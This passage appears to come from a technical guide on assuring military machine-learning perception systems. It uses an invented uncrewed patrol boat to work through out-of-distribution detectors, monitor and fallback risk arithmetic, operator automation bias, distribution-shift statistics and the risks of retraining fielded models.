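An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. A strict threshold stops more of the unfamiliar ones but flags more familiar ones too. The main families of detector differ in how they produce the score:

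| Family | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores | How strongly the classifier favours one label | Wrong labels can have high scores |
| Feature distance | How far the network's internal description of the image lies from those of training images | The network may never have learned the features that set the new object apart |
| Reconstruction and density | How well a second model, built from familiar images, can rebuild the image, or how probable it finds the image | A better model of familiar images can be a worse detector |
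| Ensembles | How far several models disagree | Models with the same training data can agree on the same mistake |
| Training with outliers | How closely the image resembles examples of "something else" | Works mainly for outliers like those in the examples |

Li and colleagues demonstrated several of these weaknesses. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-distance detector separated the dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance. In another test, they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "something else" class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice. A swimmer class trained on dummies in orange suits could likewise miss a child in dark clothes.

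Krumpl and colleagues provide the closest published figures to the patrol boat's problem, although their objects are nuts, grains and rubbish. They photographed more than three million items falling through an industrial sorting machine and tested 22 detectors on them. The table shows the share of unfamiliar items that passed as familiar:

| Unfamiliar items | Best detector, 95% of familiar items kept | Classifier's confidence, 95% kept | Best detector, 99% kept |
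|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 35.7% | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| Non-food objects, such as glass | 19.8% | 60.7% | 36.9% |
| Unrelated pictures, such as landscapes | 0.0% | 57.2% | 0.0% |

The best detector, GRAM, compares activity inside the network with the activity that training images produce. It stopped every landscape but did much worse on objects that resembled the familiar ones. Some of its mistakes would surprise a person. In the almond-sorting task, it let through 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. A new type of low fishing boat looks like other boats, so it is closer to the "other foods" row than to the landscapes.

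The ranking of detectors changes with the data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that ODIN, an older method, let through an average of 63.8% of unfamiliar images in tests on a standard set of small photographs. In the sorting-machine tests, ODIN let through an average of 33.9%. The team therefore cannot choose a detector from a published table and needs to run its own test, with craft that were not used to develop the classifier or the detector.

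Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not catch every object the model misses. Hodge and colleagues distinguish conditions outside the ODD, conditions inside it that the training data barely cover, and conditions that the data cover but the model learned badly. For the patrol boat, the first might be fog, the second grey skiffs, and the third white yachts that it misses for no obvious reason. The detector would be unlikely to flag the yachts because they resemble the training images. It may also flag unfamiliar images that are harmless. The review describes a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings, whose uncertainty may rise under a black one although the colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions.

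If the camera takes ten images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. The team could require flags on eight of the last ten images before the fallback acts. This prevents isolated errors from triggering the fallback, but a patch of glare can still produce a long run of false alarms, and at full speed the vehicle travels ten metres during each second of waiting. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer report the longest time it can take. The contract should specify a maximum delay as well as both error rates.

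Li and colleagues would probably regard this as too much effort for a method with the wrong objective. The York review is more favourable and treats detection as one part of a system of monitors. A detector that stops six unfamiliar craft in ten is worth fitting to the patrol boat, but the safety case should not depend on it alone.

### What a monitor does to the collision rating

The same calculation applies to any monitor, whether it uses an unfamiliar-image detector, a thermal camera or both. In the patrol area, the classifier misses 13.2% of craft. If the monitor catches a share *c* of those misses, and the fallback always prevents the collision, then:

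remaining miss rate = 13.2% × (1 − *c*)

The table uses the earlier assumptions of 1,000 encounters in a boat's service life and one collision per 50,000 misses. It also assumes that the monitor flags 2% of the craft that the classifier recognised correctly.

| Per 1,000 encounters | No monitor | Monitor catches 80% | Monitor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses caught | 0 | 106 | 66 |
| Misses remaining | 132 (13.2%) | 26 (2.6%) | 66 (6.6%) |
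| Needless fallbacks | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Collision probability | 0.0026 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |
| Probability level | Occasional | Remote | Occasional |

The level changes at a miss rate of 5%, so the monitor has to catch at least 62% of the misses. If it catches 80% but the fallback succeeds only 90% of the time, together they handle 72% of the misses, which is still enough.

The sorting-machine results suggest that it would be hard to do this with an unfamiliar-image detector alone. On similar objects, the best detector caught 64% of unfamiliar items while flagging 5% of familiar ones, and 45% while flagging 1%. The comparison is rough because the detector was catching unfamiliar items rather than classifier errors, but catching 80% while flagging 2% looks optimistic.

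A monitor can also perform better in testing than at sea. Suppose it catches every yacht or other common craft that the classifier misses, but only 45% of the missed fishing boats, because its designers used the same marina photographs. In the developers' test, the classifier missed 96 common craft and 60 fishing boats. The monitor catches 96 + 27 = 123 of these 156, or 79%. In the patrol area, the classifier misses 12 common craft and 120 fishing boats per 1,000 encounters, and the monitor catches 12 + 54 = 66 of these 132, or 50%. The team would therefore rate the likelihood of a collision as *remote* when it is actually *occasional*.

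Backup sensors need the same scrutiny. A second camera with the same classifier adds almost nothing, and a different classifier trained on the same photographs may not add much more. Barker and colleagues include radar in their example because it works on another physical principle, but the patrol boat's radar is also weak on low wooden craft. A thermal camera responds to warm engines and bodies, whatever the colour of the hull, though it may do badly on a hot afternoon. Tests should measure the share of the classifier's misses that the backup detects, because a thermal camera that finds 80% of all craft could still find only half of those the classifier misses.

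As the classifier improves, a larger share of the fallbacks triggered by the monitor will be needless. The current figure is 17 of the 123 fallbacks per 1,000 encounters. If retraining raised recall to 99% for every type of craft, the same monitor would catch eight misses and raise about 20 false alarms, so seven fallbacks in ten would be needless. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. Operators who learn that the monitor is usually wrong will start to override it, so the team should reset the threshold whenever the classifier changes.

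### When stopping is dangerous

The hazard analysis showed that stopping the boat can be unsafe when a ferry is close behind. If glare triggers every monitor at once, ten boats may stop in the shipping lane. More than a dozen boats idled in a similar way during the US Navy's exercise in May 2025.

Suppose that each time the boat stops under fire in combat, the navy has a one in 1,000 chance of losing it. Over 1,000 encounters, the monitor that catches 80% of misses produces 123 fallbacks and an expected loss of 0.12 boats. Those fallbacks prevent about 0.002 collisions, so the navy would lose about 58 boats for each collision it prevented.

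Whether that is too many is a matter of judgement. A commander might accept it for uncrewed boats on a distant patrol but refuse it if each boat screens a ship with 200 people aboard. The ratio also depends on the assumed rate of one collision per 50,000 misses, and the actual rate could be very different if refugees in overloaded boats are fleeing the same fight.

The team can avoid part of the dilemma by designing a fallback between full speed and a dead stop. The boat could slow to eight knots and steer by radar and thermal camera, or go back along the track it has just covered, which was clear a minute ago. Barker and colleagues recommend such fallbacks, in which the system drops to a controlled, degraded state or a lower level of autonomy. Handing control to a person ashore works only while the radio link is up, and an enemy will try to jam it.

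An enemy can also exploit the monitor. If the boats stop for unfamiliar objects, a few painted tarpaulins on floats could keep them out of the channel. This is a reason to test the fallback against a red team, but not to remove it, because the boats meet far more fishermen than saboteurs.

A combat setting that keeps the boat moving needs its own hazard log entry and risk acceptance. A named commander should switch it on, for a stated area and period. If the software switched it on whenever it detected a threat, a false detection would disable the protection against other false detections.

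### The operator as a control

Human supervision belongs near the bottom of the order of precedence, yet many projects rely heavily on it. On the patrol boat at twenty knots, the operator has about eight seconds to notice a skiff the system has missed and send the stop command. If she looks at each of her four screens for five seconds in turn, fifteen seconds pass before she returns to the first, so a skiff can appear there and the time to stop can run out while she is looking at the others. Her supervision therefore depends on limiting the boat to ten knots, which gives her 28 seconds, enough to look at every screen at least once.

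Extra time is not always enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Patriot's software classified tracks by rules that engineers had written, not by a learned model, and it mistook the Tornado for a missile attacking the battery's radar.

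The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that those rules were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado had not responded to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery lacked its full communications equipment. The crew, who were trained to react quickly and trust the system, had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

A task force of the US Defense Science Board (2005) also criticised the Patriot batteries' largely automatic operation and wanted operators to have more control. It noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The patrol boat's operators face a similar problem, because nearly everything their boats meet is harmless.

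*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a more recent experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI might therefore make operators more trusting without improving their judgement, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, with no operational duties and no career at stake.

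The patrol boat's team can test its own operators in a simulator during ordinary training shifts. It can add footage of skiffs that the classifier missed to the video and count how many operators stop the boat in time. Half the shifts should show the classifier's labels and half the plain video, to show whether the labels draw attention away from unlabelled craft. The test has to last for whole shifts, because an operator who expects a skiff every few minutes will be more alert than one who has seen nothing for three hours. Until the team has the results, it should leave the stop command out of the collision calculation.

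## Preparing for drift and detecting it in service

The team chose the patrol boat's controls based on the classifier's measured miss rate. That rate stops being reliable when the craft, light or water differ from those in the tests. The team therefore has to find out before service how much different changes would reduce performance, and then watch for those changes at sea. All figures for the boat are again invented.

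### Three kinds of shift

Let *X* be an image and *Y* its correct label. The joint distribution *P*(*X*, *Y*) describes how often each image occurs with each label. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as a difference between this distribution in the source *s*, which supplied the training data, and in the target *t*, where the system operates:

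*P*ₛ(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*X*, *Y*)

In *covariate shift*, the images change but the correct label for any given image does not:

*P*ₛ(*X*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*X*), while *P*ₛ(*Y* | *X*) = *P*ₜ(*Y* | *X*)

A tank detector trained on summer photographs faces covariate shift when it snows. The correct label for a tank is unchanged, but few of the training images look like tanks in snow. Liu and colleagues use the formula for covariate shift to describe what they call individual selection bias.

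In *label shift*, some classes become more common and others rarer, but each class looks the same as before:

*P*ₛ(*Y*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*Y*), while *P*ₛ(*X* | *Y*) = *P*ₜ(*X* | *Y*)

When civilians evacuate a town, most of the vehicles left on its roads may be military, although each truck looks the same as it did the week before. Arithmetic can correct a classifier's estimates for such a change if the new proportions are known. Suppose the patrol boat's classifier learned from equal numbers of buoys and small craft, and rates a distant shape as 80% likely to be a buoy and 20% a craft. When the fishing season opens, only 20% of such shapes are buoys. Multiplying each figure by the change in its class's share gives 80 × (20 ÷ 50) = 32 for the buoy and 20 × (80 ÷ 50) = 32 for the craft, so the two are now equally likely and the boat should give way.

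In *concept shift*, the same image calls for a different label:

*P*ₛ(*Y* | *X*) ≠ *P*ₜ(*Y* | *X*)

Label shift changes these probabilities too, as the buoy shows, so engineers usually reserve the term "concept shift" for cases in which the meaning of the image has changed. Colijn and Podar mention changed legal definitions, which could make a vehicle that was a lawful target a protected one even though it looks the same. A change of enemy uniform can cause covariate shift if the new pattern is one that nobody has photographed, or concept shift if the detector learned the new uniform as friendly. Concept shift of this kind cannot be detected from the images alone.

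### Where shift comes from

Much shift comes from ordinary variation in surroundings and sensors. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists climate, day and night, and sensor position and resolution among the reasons test data may differ from the real world. Infrared cameras depend less on visible light, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts within and between collections of infrared drone footage, which vary in terrain, altitude, viewpoint, weather and sensor.

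The system's owner can also cause shift. If the navy fits a taller mast, the camera views every skiff from a steeper angle. Paragraph 175 of JSP 936 requires a team to analyse and mitigate the differences when it moves AI to a system with different hardware or inputs, and paragraph 176 requires proof of satisfactory performance after a substantive change to the host system. A mechanic who replaces a camera bracket may not think of the work as a change to the AI, so the maintenance schedule should mark the parts that affect the image.

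Unlike snow, an enemy changes how tanks look in response to the tank detector. When the detector works, enemy crews cover their tanks with branches, and they keep whichever disguise defeats it. A long record of good results against the old appearance is then poor evidence of how the detector will perform next month. Attempts to deceive a successful detector are predictable, and paragraph 193 of JSP 936 says that risk analyses should include the predictable behaviour of others in adversarial as well as benign surroundings.

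### How much performance natural shift costs

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) report the published test closest to a battlefield case. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct labels and well-placed boxes, was 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting lowered the score most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the shape visible, lowered it by about 11 points.

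The vehicles were mostly close to the camera and easy to see, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The result does not show that branches prevent an AI detector from finding a tank. The test also used only 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from the web.

Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 versions of object detectors to find replica landmines on the ground in Italy and tested them on scenes from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American scenes. The version that scored best in Italy lost almost half its score, while another lost less than a tenth. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, found smaller losses when they trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another.

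| Test | Model | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles, then camouflaged | GroundingDINO | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Landmines, Italy then United States | YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| Landmines, Italy then United States | RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 |
| Aerial scenes, second collection | ResNet-18 | 98.2 | 84.4 |
| Aerial scenes, second collection | ViT-B/16 | 98.8 | 91.5 |

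The three tests use different scores, so the table's figures can be compared only within a test. In the landmine test, the models' ranking in Italy poorly predicted their ranking in America, and larger models were not reliably more robust than small ones. RF-DETR-Large was also slow, processing 22 images a second against 401 for YOLOv12-Small on the same powerful processor. A small boat's computer would process far fewer.

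These results are a little more encouraging than earlier ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reported that training methods that protected classifiers against artificial changes gave little or no consistent benefit on real ones, and that even 1,000 times more training data was far from closing the performance gap. Some current detectors keep most of their performance on at least one natural shift, but a particular detector may not do so on the next one.

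Lekhak and colleagues also found that part of an apparent loss in performance can come from labelling errors. The original American labels had swapped the two types of mine. Correcting them raised the average score of five detectors from 10.1 to 35.0 without any change to the detectors. A team that sees performance collapse should check its labels before attributing the loss to the model.

### Testing on shifted data before fielding

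The easiest way to test a model on shifted data is to divide up data the team already has. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) describes splitting satellite images by longitude, training on the western half and testing on the eastern. Another test leaves one class out of training and then tests the model on it. For the patrol boat, the developers could train a trial version on data from the inner harbour and test it on data from the outer harbour, or leave every inflatable out of training and then test the model on inflatables.

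Such splits change several things at once. The outer harbour has bigger waves, different boats and less shelter from the sun, so a low score there does not show which difference caused it. *RSPDBench* (2026) makes this criticism of existing shift benchmarks for satellite and aerial images, and instead degrades the images in controlled ways. *REOBench* (2025) applies twelve kinds of artificial disturbance and reports noticeable drops in performance, which vary with the model and the task. Given the 2020 finding, the team should use artificial fog and blur to learn which condition hurts the classifier, and real photographs to estimate the size of the effect.

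The boat's team could also sort real photographs by glare, wave height and distance, and check for failures in each group. In *Why Domain Matters*, Wille, Miller and colleagues (2026) group underwater images by appearance, scene and camera geometry, and show that an overall score hides failures in particular surroundings.

Suppose a later version of the classifier misses 4% of craft on average in the patrol area, and the team measures its misses at different levels of visibility:

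| Visibility | Craft missed |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 3% |
| 3 km | 4% |
| 2 km | 6% |
| 1 km | 25% |

The decline is gradual at first and then steep. The collision risk becomes High when the miss rate reaches 5%. By linear interpolation between the second and third rows, this happens at a visibility of about 2.5 kilometres. The operational design domain allows patrols in visibility as low as two kilometres, so the team should raise that minimum. It could also set an alert at three kilometres, while there is still time to bring the boat home.

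A table like this covers one condition at a time. Haze and a low sun together may be worse than the separate results suggest, so the team should test the combinations that occur in the harbour. Paragraph 171 of JSP 936 also requires the team to demonstrate safe behaviour with inputs from outside the ODD. For the bottom row, that means showing that the boat slows down in thick fog, whatever the classifier's output.

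### What to monitor at sea

The Ministry of Defence requires a team to monitor both the operating environment, to make sure that the system stays within its ODD (paragraph 179), and the system's performance, to make sure that it remains acceptable (paragraph 180). A boat can fail either check while passing the other. If the fishermen buy grey boats, the classifier's miss rate may double even though the light, waves and position are all within limits. In fog, the classifier might do well by luck, but the boat would still be operating in conditions in which nobody has shown it to be safe.

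Four kinds of measurement serve these duties:

| Measurement | Example for the patrol boat | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Visibility, waves, weekly tally of craft | Covers only the conditions on the list |
| Inputs | Brightness and sharpness of images | Many changes are harmless |
| Outputs | Share of each label; disagreement with the thermal camera | A real change in traffic looks like an error |
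| Outcomes | Misses in a labelled sample; near misses | Slow and expensive to collect |

The first and last rows mainly serve paragraphs 179 and 180 respectively. The middle two rows give early warnings for both paragraphs, but they cannot show whether performance is acceptable.

Monitoring is easier if the model does not change in service. For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025) recommends that early learned components remain fixed after training and operate within a defined ODD. If the patrol boat's classifier is fixed and its output changes, the cause must be in the camera, the rest of the boat or the world outside.

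### Three drift statistics

A drift statistic compares a reference sample, usually from the accepted tests, with a recent sample from service. Suppose the team sorts its reference images by brightness into four equal groups, from darkest to brightest. In service, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of recent images fall into the same four brightness ranges.

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares running totals. *F*(*x*) is the share of images with a brightness of *x* or less, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two samples:

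*D* = max |*F*ₛ(*x*) − *F*ₜ(*x*)|

The cumulative reference totals at the edges of the groups are 25%, 50% and 75%, and the new ones are 10%, 30% and 60%. The largest gap is 20 points, so *D* is at least 0.20. For two large samples of *n* images each, a gap above a limit of about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ *n*) would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100 images in each sample, the limit is 0.19, so the test raises an alarm. With 10,000, the limit is 0.019, and the test will raise an alarm over a change in brightness too small to matter.

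The test handles one number at a time. A team that tests twenty properties of the images every week at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a week. Separate tests can also miss a change in how properties occur together. If grey hulls used to appear mostly on bright days and now appear mostly on dull ones, hull colour and brightness may each look normal when tested alone.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* can detect that. It uses a function *k* that scores how similar two images are, from 0 to 1, normally based on the network's internal description of them. The squared statistic is:

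MMD² = average *k* within the reference sample + average *k* within the new sample − 2 × average *k* between the samples

If both samples come from the same distribution, images resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, and the statistic is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within one sample, 0.62 within the other and 0.50 between them, the statistic is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. To judge whether 0.22 is large, a program shuffles all the images into two random groups, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high, the program raises an alarm. The test may miss a change if the internal description of the images leaves out whatever makes the new boats different.

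The *population stability index*, familiar from credit scoring, adds up the changes in each group. With *p* for the reference share and *q* for the new one:

PSI = sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

| Brightness | *p* | *q* | *q* − *p* | ln(*q* ÷ *p*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Dark | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Bright | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
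| Brightest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |

The total is about 0.23, just below the 0.25 above which, by a common convention, the index signals a large shift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, however, raised an alarm on the same shares with 100 images in each sample. The 0.25 threshold does not come from any calculation about patrol boats, and dividing the images into ten groups instead of four changes the index.

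### The same index with better or worse results

Neither the index nor the other two statistics use the correct labels, so they contain no information about errors. Three invented cases show how far apart shift and harm can be. In each, the classifier missed 4% of craft before the change:

| Brightness | Misses if darkness is the problem | Misses if glare is the problem | Misses after the fleet changes its boats |
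|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Dark | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Bright | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Brightest | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Index | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Average after the change | 3% | 5% | 8% |

In the first two cases, the images become brighter as in the calculation above, so the brightness index is the same. In the first, the classifier performs poorly in the dark, and the change helps it. In the second, it performs poorly in glare, and misses rise to the level at which the collision risk becomes High. In the third case, brightness stays the same, but new grey boats double the miss rate. A manager who watched only the brightness index would be as likely to investigate the first case as the second, and would overlook the third, which is the worst.

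Measuring more features of the input would help detect the grey boats, since a statistic based on hull colour might change when they appear. But even a perfect comparison of images can fail to detect concept shift, because the images may not have changed. The team therefore needs a measure of shift to decide when to investigate, and a separate measure of errors to understand what it has found.

### False alarms and delay

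To measure errors, people have to watch recorded video and mark every craft, including those in stretches that the classifier labelled as open water. Suppose they mark a random sample of 100 craft a week from all ten boats and count the misses. At the normal rate they expect four. The table shows what different alarm lines would do if the true rate suddenly doubled to 8%:

| Alarm if misses reach | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm each week after doubling | Average delay |
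|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 weeks | 70% | 1.4 weeks |
| 9 | 1 year | 41% | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 | Nearly 3 years | 28% | 3.6 weeks |

With an alarm at nine, the boats would sail for two and a half weeks on average before anyone noticed the drift. In that time, if each boat meets 20 craft a day, the fleet would meet 3,500 craft and miss 280 of them instead of 140. An alarm at seven would shorten the delay by about a week, but the team would investigate five or six false alarms a year and people may stop taking the alarm seriously. Marking more craft would reduce both the delay and the false alarms, but it takes more hours. Real drift is usually gradual, so the actual delays would be longer.

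Statistics on inputs are faster because they need no labels, but they involve the same choice between speed and reliability. Almansour and Tonguz tested several detectors on windows of 16, 32 or 64 aerial images from a shifted collection. Larger windows generally made detection more reliable but take longer to fill. With only 16 images, one statistic did well and another did badly, and the same statistic's performance varied with the model and the kind of shift. Their detection rate counts only shifted windows, so it does not measure how often each detector would raise a false alarm.

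Their windows also held separate photographs, whereas a patrol boat's camera fills a 64-image window in under seven seconds with views of the same patch of sea. The statistic would jump every time the boat turned towards the sun. The team should sample images from many encounters and compare them with reference images taken in similar conditions.

### Missing labels in war

A team that can label its video within a week in peacetime may not learn for months in combat whether a detector was right, if it ever does. Smoke hides the result of a strike, nobody can visit the site, and the analysts who could label the video have other work. The data that come back are also biased. A drone that overlooked an air-defence vehicle may have been shot down with its recordings aboard, so recordings from the surviving drones make the detector look better than it was.

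People short of time tend to check only what the system reported, which can hide a rise in what it missed. In the landmine test, the detector D-FINE-XLarge found 76% of the mines in Italy but 36% in America, even though the share of its detections that were correct rose from 91% to 98%. An analyst who reviewed only the detections would have concluded that the detector had improved.

When labels are scarce, there are other ways to check the classifier. A navy crew can drive a skiff past each patrol boat once a week and record whether the classifier recognises it. This gives a correct label immediately, but only for that skiff. Analysts can also start with clips on which the classifier and the thermal camera disagree. They must still review a small random sample of other clips, because both can miss the same craft.

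Paragraph 180 of JSP 936 recommends that a relevant expert also check the output when AI supports important or risky decisions. Each check can become a labelled example if somebody records it. The expert should see the raw image as well as the system's answer, and should sometimes look where the system reported nothing.

A falling score can also mean that the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that standard measures do not separate harder data from a model's failure to adapt. A fair check for the boat is to show experienced lookouts the same video. If they miss the new craft too, better training photographs may not help much, and the remedy is for the boat to slow down or stay away.

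### When the enemy adapts faster than the team

According to CSIS, the European Defence Agency warned in 2025 that defence AI needs updates faster than a full qualification cycle for each one allows. Stein and colleagues measured how much camouflage can reduce a detector's performance, and Colijn and Podar describe training data going out of date as a conflict continues. None of these works gives a dated sequence of countermeasures and retraining from a recent war, so a manager cannot use them to decide whether to plan for a cycle of days, weeks or months.

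The manager can still calculate how long a model would be out of date for a given enemy cycle. Suppose an enemy changes the appearance of its boats every 60 days, and the navy takes 17 days to notice and another 28 to retrain, test and install a new model. The old model is then used against boats it was not trained on for 45 days out of 60, or 75% of the time. If the enemy changes its boats every 30 days, they will have changed again before each new model is installed.

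If the navy restricts what the system may do as soon as it notices the problem, the period of unrecognised danger falls to 17 days in 60, or 28%. The system does less useful work in the remaining 28 days, but nobody relies on it for tasks it can no longer do. Retraining is usually too slow to be the first response to an adapting enemy.

Preparation can shorten the cycle. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing program to add artificial camouflage to a quarter of the training images, and the score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9 with no loss on ordinary vehicles. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. However, the gains depended on the type of camouflage. The best program did well with foliage and netting but gave no benefit against multi-spectral camouflage until the researchers adapted it with 14 examples, and the mixture that worked best against that type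 did worse overall. An enemy can also choose a disguise that the engineers did not imagine. The navy should therefore record in the hazard log when each countermeasure appeared, when someone noticed it and when the response took effect, so that it at least learns how long it takes to notice and respond.

### The response ladder

An alarm is useful only if somebody knows what to do about it. CSIS recommends that contracts name the conditions that prompt a retraining decision and the person who makes it. Its suggested conditions are signs of drift, incident reports from operators, significant changes in the environment and changes in policy. The same approach suits the quicker steps that come before retraining:

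| Step | Trigger | Action for the patrol boats | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One alarm from any measurement | Inspect the camera; label 400 more craft within three days | In-service safety manager |
| Restrict the operating domain | Miss rate above 5%, or a new type of craft in the tally | Ten knots; no patrols near the moorings | In-service safety manager |
| Add human checks | The navy needs a patrol that the restrictions would forbid | One operator per boat, watching plain video | Harbour operations officer |
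| Withdraw | Miss rate above 10%, a collision, or no working monitor | Boats stay in port | Duty holder |

Investigators should check the ordinary explanations first. A sudden change in brightness on one boat is probably due to a dirty lens or a faulty camera, while a slow change on all ten is more likely due to the season or the harbour. Investigators can then use the extra labelling to determine whether errors have risen. If the system missed 32 of 400 craft, its miss rate is probably between 6% and 11%, which is enough to justify restrictions without waiting for another week's sample.

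The manager need not take the escalating responses in order. A near miss with a family in an inflatable is a reason to impose the restrictions first and investigate afterwards. A departure from the ODD, which paragraph 179 is meant to detect, should also lead to a restriction, even if no error has been found. If performance falls below the acceptable level under paragraph 180, the boats may have to stop even though every condition on the ODD list is normal.

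Human checks come third because an operator has little time to react at twenty knots. Assigning one operator to each boat helps only if the boats keep to the lower speed. It also requires ten operators instead of three, which most navies could not sustain for long.

The team should lift a restriction only when a fresh labelled sample, taken in the conditions that caused the trouble, shows an acceptable miss rate. A drift statistic that has returned to normal is not enough, because the weather may have improved while the grey boats are still there. The duty holder should also know in advance what will replace the patrols if the system is withdrawn.

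### Platforms that cannot send data home

All of this depends on video reaching the shore. A boat on a distant patrol may have no link, an enemy may jam the signal, or the commander may order radio silence because transmissions reveal the boat's position. The boat must then do some of the monitoring itself.

Simple statistics take up very little bandwidth. The boat could send the four brightness counts and four label counts, eight numbers in all, in a single short burst when it is able to transmit. The boat's computer must also be able to run the calculation. Almansour and Tonguz found that the same Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in one software library than in another, so the team should measure the delay with its own software and hardware.

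If the boat saves only the clips in which the classifier found something, it keeps no footage of what the classifier missed. It should also save a random sample of all its video, the clips in which the thermal camera's results did not match the classifier's, and a record of the conditions at the time. Crews can collect the recordings when the boat returns, and analysts can label them before its next patrol.

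The boat has no correct labels at sea, so it cannot measure its own miss rate. Its software can therefore carry out only the steps that depend on inputs and operating conditions, such as slowing down when the images look unfamiliar. These steps need to allow for false alarms. If each of ten isolated boats checks its inputs once a day with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the fleet will have about three false alarms a month. That rate is tolerable if a false alarm slows a boat to ten knots, but may not be if it stops the boat in hostile water.

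The time since the last outside check can also limit what the boat does. It might slow to ten knots after 14 days without a check and head home after 30, regardless of its own statistics. These periods would have to be much shorter in a fast-changing war, and the commander who extends them should sign to accept the added risk.

A one-way attack drone destroys its camera and recordings when it hits its target, so the team has to learn how it performed from what it transmitted, from aircraft watching the same area, and from reports by troops on the ground. If none of these is available, the team cannot meet the duty in paragraph 180 by monitoring individual flights. It can instead fly recoverable drones with the same model over the same area, count their errors, and stop using the one-way version there when the count becomes too high.

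## Updating a fielded model

A team that finds its classifier has drifted will usually retrain it on recent data. The patrol boat's hull, camera and steering rules stay the same, but the retrained model is different from the one the team tested, so the evidence in the safety case no longer describes the model aboard. The new model may recognise the grey plastic boats but miss craft that the old one recognised, which is called an update regression. As before, all figures for the boat are invented.

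The British Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviours after an update (paragraph 172 of JSP 936). A team that intends to modify a model must also have procedures to keep the model's behaviour acceptable, including steps to understand and manage any change in risk (paragraph 181). Users must take part in testing after retraining (paragraph 122), so the operators ashore need to help test the new model before it goes to sea.

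The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the retesting rule for American weapons and would apply if the boat carried a gun. Section 3 requires appropriate testing of any change made after initial operational testing, to ensure that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". More detailed clauses cover new *operating states*, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. Adding a "swimmer" label would probably create a new operating state, but retraining the classifier with the same four labels might not, even if it then missed twice as many yachts. The directive does not define "critical safety features", so the project's test plan should state that recognising each type of craft is one.

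### How retraining damages old skills

The loss of old skills, or catastrophic forgetting, can follow directly from the way training works. Suppose the developers take the fielded classifier and continue training it on 2,000 winter photographs of fishing boats. At each step, the training program adjusts the model's numbers, θ, to reduce its error on the new photographs, *L*ₙₑw:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*ₙₑw

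Here η is the size of the step, and the gradient ∇*L*ₙₑw shows how the error changes with each number in θ. The error on the old photographs, *L*ₒₗd, does not appear in the formula. For a small step, it changes by about:

−η (∇*L*ₒₗd · ∇*L*ₙₑw)

If the product in brackets is positive, the step improves the classifier on both fishing boats and yachts. If it is negative, each improvement on fishing boats makes the classifier worse at yachts, and nothing in the training program counteracts this.

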